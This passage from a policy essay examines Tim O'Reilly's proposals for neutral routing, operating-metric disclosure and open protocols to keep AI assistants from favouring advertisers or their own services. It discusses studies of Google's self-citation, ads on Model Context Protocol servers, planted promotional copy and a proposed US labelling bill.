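As a remedy, O'Reilly proposes neutrality in routing, which applies the original principle of organic search to an assistant's choice of service. The assistant should "surface the best result for the user", regardless of what the platform earns from it. It could still choose paid services. O'Reilly points out that Google's organic ranking could put a New York Times article first even though readers need a subscription, because the ranking ignored price.

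The principle is harder to apply to a widget than to a list. On a search page, the second-best booking site appears below the best one, and the traveller can compare them. If the assistant shows only one site, a tiny difference in its estimate of quality gives all the business to one company. The assistant also has to decide what "best" means when one site has the cheaper room and the other has free cancellation. The company running the assistant could follow the principle sincerely and still face a reasonable complaint from the site it left out.

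Even if a chatbot routes requests neutrally, the service it chooses could sell places in its own results. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for this in services that use the Model Context Protocol, a common set of rules by which AI models call outside tools. They found signs of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible servers, or 0.57%. The practice is rare, at least among services that do not require a login, but it is poorly disclosed. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Even when an ad is labelled, the traveller sees the label only if the model passes it on.

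### Google's links to Google

The best measurements of self-preferencing concern Google, whose AI search features show their sources. *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* (Deda, 2026) analysed 1.3 million citations in Google AI Mode's answers to 68,313 search terms in February 2026. Google.com accounted for 17.4% of the citations, up from 5.7% in June 2025. In travel, which includes the Lisbon hotel, its share was 53.2%.

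Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking visibility in search. Of the links to Google, 59% opened a page of ordinary search results and 36% a business profile. A hotel's profile may be what the traveller wants. A page of search results is harder to defend as a source, because it adds a step before the traveller reaches a website outside Google and gives Google another chance to show ads. The figures show that Google increasingly sends people back to Google, but they don't measure whether a better source was available.

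A comparison of the AI's citations with Google's own organic ranking comes closer to a proper test of self-preferencing, much as the Amazon study used Amazon's ranking to judge its ads. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, was the most-cited site in the AI summaries above Google's US results for health questions. The first organic result for a typical health search is not a YouTube video. This suggests that YouTube is more prominent in the summaries than in ordinary search, although some people may find videos easier to follow than medical websites.

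AI summaries can depart from the organic ranking without being worse. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8% of the sites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results, yet the cited sites were more credible overall than the first-page sites. To show harmful self-preferencing, researchers would need to find Google citing its own pages when its organic ranking included a better one.

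Nobody can make the same comparison for ChatGPT, which has no public organic ranking. Its answers also vary a great deal. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, on average only 18% of all the products it named appeared in both answers. It still expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini.

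The audit did not test for paid favouritism, but it shows why a single suspicious answer is weak evidence of it. Auditors would have to ask the same question many times and check whether the pattern of answers changed when a company signed or ended a deal. They would also need to use the public product rather than the version sold to software developers. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to both versions of ChatGPT moments apart, the two shared, on average, only 12% of the websites they cited.

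A chatbot's steady preference for a brand would not prove a deal either. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had consistent favourites. In at least half of the topics tested, the favourite appeared in the top five more than 80% of the time. This is compatible with the variation in ChatGPT's answers, since a model can keep recommending the same brand but name different products.

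### Planted promotion

A hotel that cannot buy a place in a chatbot's answer can try to influence the text the model draws on. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* compares this with search engine optimization, the business of getting web pages to rank higher in search results. This influence harms the AI company, since its answers get worse and it earns nothing.

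Chu and Hou measured the effect of such text. They gave skincare products marketing copy written in an authoritative style, including invented clinical evidence, and found that it helped a lesser-known brand as much as an extra 0.17 points in its rating. This small gain was enough to overcome the famous brands' advantage when products were otherwise equal. The researchers supplied the text directly, whereas a hotel would first have to get its claims into the sources that an assistant searches.

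When every brand used the same tactic, each brand's payoff on the study's measure of success fell from 0.802 to 0.007, while brands that did not use it received no recommendations. Every hotel in Lisbon would have a reason to pay for exaggerated copy, though none would gain much from it and travellers would get less reliable advice.

### What suppliers lose

Even an assistant that favours no one can hurt the people who supply its information. Suppose a travel writer visits Lisbon's hotels and publishes reviews on a website that earns money from ads. If an assistant summarizes the reviews well enough, travellers have no reason to visit the site, and the writer earns less for the same work.

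Pew Research Center followed almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. They also ended their session more often after seeing a summary (26% versus 16%). Part of the gap may arise because Google shows summaries more often for questions that need only a short answer. A study described in ProMarket gives better evidence that Google's design matters, because the loss of clicks to outside sites was concentrated where the summary appeared above the organic results.

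Lost clicks are not in themselves a sign of economic rent. A traveller who gets a good answer without opening five websites is better off, and a hotel reviewer isn't entitled to visits that readers don't need. But the loss becomes a problem if the reviewer stops writing and the assistant has nothing new to summarize. O'Reilly says content owners are already blocking automated collection of their pages, suing and sharing less. He blames AI companies' disregard for intellectual property, both in training models and in answering questions.

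Some large suppliers have negotiated payment or access terms instead. OpenAI has an agreement with the publisher Axel Springer, and both OpenAI and Google have deals for Reddit's data. These agreements give suppliers a reason to keep their material available, but they also influence which sources an assistant can use. The Lisbon travel writer is unlikely to get such a deal. If writers like this give up while hotels keep paying for promotional copy, assistants will have fewer honest reviews to use.

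## The disclosures O'Reilly proposes

If a chatbot company started to favour its partners, its managers would probably see the effect in their own metrics long before outsiders noticed. O'Reilly wants companies to share those metrics. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), published within months of ChatGPT's release, he proposed that AI companies regularly report their operating metrics in a common format and that independent auditors check them.

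### Accounting as the model

American companies keep their accounts under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). An independent board writes the detailed rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes listed companies follow them, and auditing firms check the results. Investors can therefore compare a company with others, or with itself a year earlier. O'Reilly found nothing like this in AI. Companies published principles such as "Avoid unfair bias", while the facts came out haphazardly in research papers, earnings calls and whistleblowers' accounts. He proposed equivalents of the board, the SEC and the auditors, and suggested the name "Generally Accepted AI Principles".

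O'Reilly also draws on the history of accounting. Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to track their own ventures, long before any regulator asked for it. He thinks AI rules should likewise begin with the measures companies already use, because regulators who don't know how the companies work will propose plausible but impractical ideas. In his reflections for the Rockefeller Foundation, he observes that AI companies all say they want their systems to be fair and helpful, and asks what they "actually measure."

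One reason to look at operations is that much of the harm appears only in use. O'Reilly compares regulators who test only the model to inspectors who examine cars at the factory and ignore the roads. Wu and colleagues' flight experiment supports this. A few sentences of instructions made the same models act like salespeople, and a laboratory test can't show what instructions an operator will give a model later.

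Financial statements don't provide the missing information. Readers can use them to trace steel into a factory and cars out of it, but the statements lump together the data, software and user attention a technology company depends on. A 2023 passage that O'Reilly includes in a list of his writings says that the annual report, known in the US as the 10-K, was designed for industrial economies, although by 2023 technology shares made up 27.3% of the American stock market. Amazon's accounts showed its advertising revenue growing, but not what was happening to its search results.

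In his 2024 essay, O'Reilly also urged regulators to record a baseline of what "good" looks like while AI companies are still trying to please everyone. If a company later changes its training or objectives to benefit itself, he wrote, "we should be able to see it in the numbers." Such a record would have made the dispute over Meta's feed easier to settle. The best time to publish one for ChatGPT was before it began showing ads in February 2026.

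Companies' own metrics will miss some harms. O'Reilly's 2023 essay cites the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who noted that measuring harms to society as a whole requires a longer view and broader measurements than companies usually take. For example, if assistants slowly put travel writers out of business, OpenAI's internal metrics might not show it.

### What companies would report

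O'Reilly's own essays name few specific metrics. Most of the detail comes from Rock's guest post and from *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), which the AI Disclosures Project's newsletter published when Anthropic was considering an IPO. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) adds incident reporting, modelled on the rules for cybersecurity.

| What a company would report | What it could reveal | Who proposed it |
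|---|---|---|
| Usage and time spent, by product line | Whether people are taking longer to get the same help | Rock; *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* |
| How the product makes money | Commissions, data licensing and special treatment for partners | *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist*, building on work by Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato |
| Data sources and how the company processes them | Which suppliers the answers depend on | Rock |
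| Records of ad auctions | Who won, at what price and in what kind of auction | Rock |
| The goals a company trains its models towards | Whether it rewards longer conversations | *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist*; O’Reilly, in more general terms |
| Incidents | Harmful outputs and failures | Strauss and colleagues; O’Reilly, citing the safety researcher Heather Frase |

The training goals would reveal the most, because they could show whether a rise in time spent was deliberate. The *Wishlist* also asks whether commercial considerations affect how strict a model's safety filters are.

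Companies would resist this item most. O'Reilly noted in 2023 that they already cite trade secrets, users' privacy and the complexity of their systems as reasons to disclose little. The *Wishlist* suggests that Europe could lead, especially if it required only non-proprietary information that companies already track. That limit could exclude the best part of the proposal, because a company could call its training goals proprietary. It would be harder to call ad load proprietary, since anyone can estimate it by using the product. Auditors could inspect secret material and publish only their conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

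### Anthropic's prospectus

By then, the project had begun to look to securities law, which already requires companies to disclose information that matters to investors. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argued that companies should report market-moving AI developments in their filings. The *Wishlist* applied this argument to Anthropic, and the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 was a first test of it.

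The prospectus includes most of the financial disclosures proposed in the *Wishlist*. It names Anthropic's computing suppliers and the sums the company has committed to each, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes as a first. Rijo puts the amount owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. The *Wishlist* had asked for these details because Amazon and Google supply and invest in Anthropic while also competing with it.

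In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reports that the 40% saving per task is one of the few concrete product figures in a filing mostly about revenue, losses and governance. Rijo also reports that 11,900 customers each bring in more than $100,000, and that business users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. These figures help investors estimate growth, but they don't show what Anthropic trains Claude to do or how Claude chooses between two partners' tools.

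OpenAI will be a harder test because, unlike Anthropic, it sells ads. Parekh reports that OpenAI's listing is now expected next year. The SEC comments on draft prospectuses before a company can sell shares, so its staff could ask OpenAI to disclose its ad load and training goals.

Securities law is poorly suited to protecting users, however, because it exists for investors, who may welcome a rising ad load. O'Reilly blames investors' demands for the decline of earlier platforms, so disclosure under securities law would send the figures first to the people whose pressure worries him. Journalists, regulators and rivals could read them too, but the SEC punishes companies for misleading shareholders, not for giving users worse answers.

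The *Wishlist* defends the system by citing Wells Fargo, where regulators and investors had the means to respond after the bank opened millions of fake accounts. But Wells Fargo was a listed company and filed its reports while it was opening those accounts. The fake accounts even inflated a figure it gave investors, the number of products its average customer held.

Companies can also report voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI Says This Is When and How* (Pearl, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal." The framework followed a serious security incident in July and does not cover how the company makes money. Companies also have a reason not to start publishing commercial metrics, since stopping later can hurt them. The *Wishlist* notes that Netflix suffered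 when it stopped reporting user numbers.

### Four invented quarters

Suppose the maker of a single assistant had to publish three operating metrics. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Quarter | Ad load | Messages per completed task | Share of recommendations that go to partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 5.0 | 30% |
| Second | 6% | 5.4 | 36% |
| Third | 9% | 6.1 | 45% |
| Fourth | 12% | 7.0 | 54% |

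Ad load tripled over the year. The company decides how many ads to show, so a regulator could treat the increase as a policy. The regulator could also combine ad load with the number of messages per task, which grew by a factor of 1.4. If messages stayed about the same length, a person completing one task saw 4.2 times as much advertising in the fourth quarter as in the first (3 × 1.4).

The rise in messages could mean that the assistant was dragging out conversations to show more ads, or that people had begun to trust it with harder tasks. Suppose that throughout the year a simple task took four messages and a complicated one took nine. If simple tasks fell from 80% to 40% of all tasks, the average would rise from 5 to 7 messages without any change in the assistant. To tell these explanations apart, the regulator would need figures for the same kinds of task in each quarter.

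A rise in partners' share of recommendations is just as hard to interpret. If the company signed a deal with the most popular booking site, the share would jump even if the assistant kept making the same recommendations. It would be more useful to know how often the assistant recommended a partner when the company's own quality scores favoured another business. New partnerships would not easily explain a rise in that figure from 2% to 15%. The Amazon study used a similar method when it judged advertised products by Amazon's own ranking.

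The three published metrics would give a regulator good reason to demand the company's internal experiments and ask who approved the changes, though they would not prove that the company had turned against its users. If no one had the power to demand answers, the company could publish the same table every quarter without changing its behavior.

A company could also game the table. To reduce messages per task, it could make its chatbot write longer answers with more ads in each, or count a task as complete sooner. The numbers also depend on how terms are defined. The *Wishlist* cites Elon Musk's complaint that bots inflated Twitter's user numbers. GAAP deals with this problem through detailed definitions and audits. O'Reilly also chooses metrics that companies already use, which gives some further protection because managers who distort a number they rely on mislead themselves. But they could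 publish a flattering number and use a different one to run the business, so auditors would need to see the internal dashboards as well as the report.

### Labels and letters

Six days after OpenAI announced its plans for ads, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company, and he sent a similar letter to Anthropic. Markey (2026) acknowledged OpenAI's safeguards but asked whether it had any commercial agreements that would influence ChatGPT's training or recommendations. He also asked whether a conversation about a personal crisis could affect the ads someone saw later, and how OpenAI would check that its disclosures worked.

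The answers to these policy questions would interest O'Reilly, but a letter is a one-time request. An answer from February 2026 could not cover a deal signed in August, and two companies' answers to the same question may not be comparable.

Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require labels for consumer assistants with more than 50,000 monthly users. The text, dated August 11, still has blanks for the bill's number and committee. A label would have to name the type of commercial relationship, appear no later than the sponsored content, and stay with the conversation if the user saved or shared it. Labels would be required even when a deal led the assistant to leave a brand out. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the law, and people harmed by a violation could sue for their losses or up to $1,000, whichever was greater.

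A label would help the traveller looking for a hotel in Lisbon if a commission had shaped the assistant's advice. But the bill covers only deals that influence an answer. If OpenAI stands by its denial about Booking.com, it would see no need for a label, and the traveller would have no way to check. The bill also appears to miss self-preferencing, because it defines sponsored content by a deal with a third party, and Google needs no such deal to favour its own pages. In other ways the wording may be too broad. Read literally, it could require a label on an answer that uses licensed news articles, and people who see labels everywhere tend to ignore them. Even rare labels may have little effect, as was the case in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

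A label can tell the traveller that an answer is sponsored, but a regulator would need to know whether, for example, the share of sponsored answers has doubled since spring. A traveller choosing a hotel has little use for a quarterly average. Magaziner's bill contains the beginnings of both kinds of disclosure, because it would make companies keep an up-to-date internal registry of every deal that influences answers, though they would not have to publish it. If the Commission's rules required companies to report how many answers each deal affected, the registry would provide the kind of operating metric O'Reilly wants.

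### From reports to protocols

By April 2026, O'Reilly had concluded that the chance to put operating metrics into AI regulation had largely passed. "Unfortunately, that window was very short," he wrote in his O'Reilly Radar essay. In the AI Disclosures Project's *Year One*, Strauss had already described the project's growing interest in designing AI markets. Magaziner's bill came later, so Congress had not lost all interest, but O'Reilly was now looking for disclosures that did not depend on legislation.

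He found them in protocols, the agreed rules that separate systems use to exchange information. When a browser requests a web page, it sends a short text identifying itself, and the website may respond differently to Chrome than to a command-line tool such as curl. O'Reilly calls this a functional disclosure. The program supplies the information because the exchange depends on it, not because a regulator asked for a report.

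A protocol for assistants could use the same approach. Before a booking service could return a hotel to ChatGPT, it might have to fill in a field stating whether the hotel had paid for its position. ChatGPT could reject any result without that field, and an auditor could inspect the messages. The Model Context Protocol does not yet ensure such disclosure, since most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found there had no explicit label. A service could also lie in a compulsory field, just as anyone can make curl identify itself as Chrome by changing one setting. Where companies can profit from lying, someone still has to check functional disclosures and penalize false ones.

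Protocols can also make it easier to switch providers. Rock's guest post cites the breakup of AT&T, after which the regional phone companies had to let rivals connect to their networks. For assistants, the equivalent would be memory that users could take with them. The AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* lists an initiative to develop open specifications for this. Portable memory would make switching easier for the heavy Claude user, and it would let anyone who suspected bad advice ask a second assistant that knew just as much about them.

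O'Reilly believes that the Model Context Protocol changed the market. Chatbots had seemed to be competing to become the next Windows, with a single winner, but a shared way of connecting to tools left room for many. The web is a reason for caution, because its protocols were also open and Google and Amazon still became gatekeepers through their rankings. An open protocol lets every hotel connect to an assistant, but it doesn't determine which hotel the assistant recommends, so O'Reilly also asks for neutrality in routing.

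Companies can also take control of the protocol. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, and whoever runs the main directory of tools could favour some over others. O'Reilly recalls that Network Solutions, which ran the early registry of internet domain names, planned to stop running it when government funding ended, until the company realized how valuable the registry was. Early mistakes can also last. He cites the researcher Venkatesh Rao's observation that protocols spread slowly but are almost impossible to dislodge, as with the 1982 email standard that is still in use. O'Reilly proposes looking for "mechanisms that no single gatekeeper can control" and seeing which competing designs work in practice.

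O'Reilly's last step is towards market design, which economists call mechanism design. The designer starts with a desired outcome and works out rules that give self-interested people a reason to bring it about. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, saw that people don't reliably reveal what they know unless it benefits them, and this applies to AI companies' metrics too. O'Reilly's favourite example is YouTube's Content ID. Music publishers wanted YouTube to remove videos that used their songs without permission, and YouTube offered them a share of the income instead. A similar arrangement could pay the Lisbon travel writer whenever an assistant used a review. But YouTube owns Content ID and sets its terms, so the example doesn't show how a market could work without a gatekeeper.

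O'Reilly has a financial interest in this part of the programme. His company is working out how to sell "skills", packages of instructions that teach AI agents to do a task, and his essay lists a market for them among the things the AI economy lacks. The AI Disclosures Project is building a prototype of such a market, which would pay the people who write the skills. He is open about the connection, and says in *Human-Pilled* (O'Reilly, 2026) that how people can earn money from their expertise matters to O'Reilly Media. This is a reason to examine his case for skills markets more critically than his case for operating metrics, which would bring his company no obvious income.
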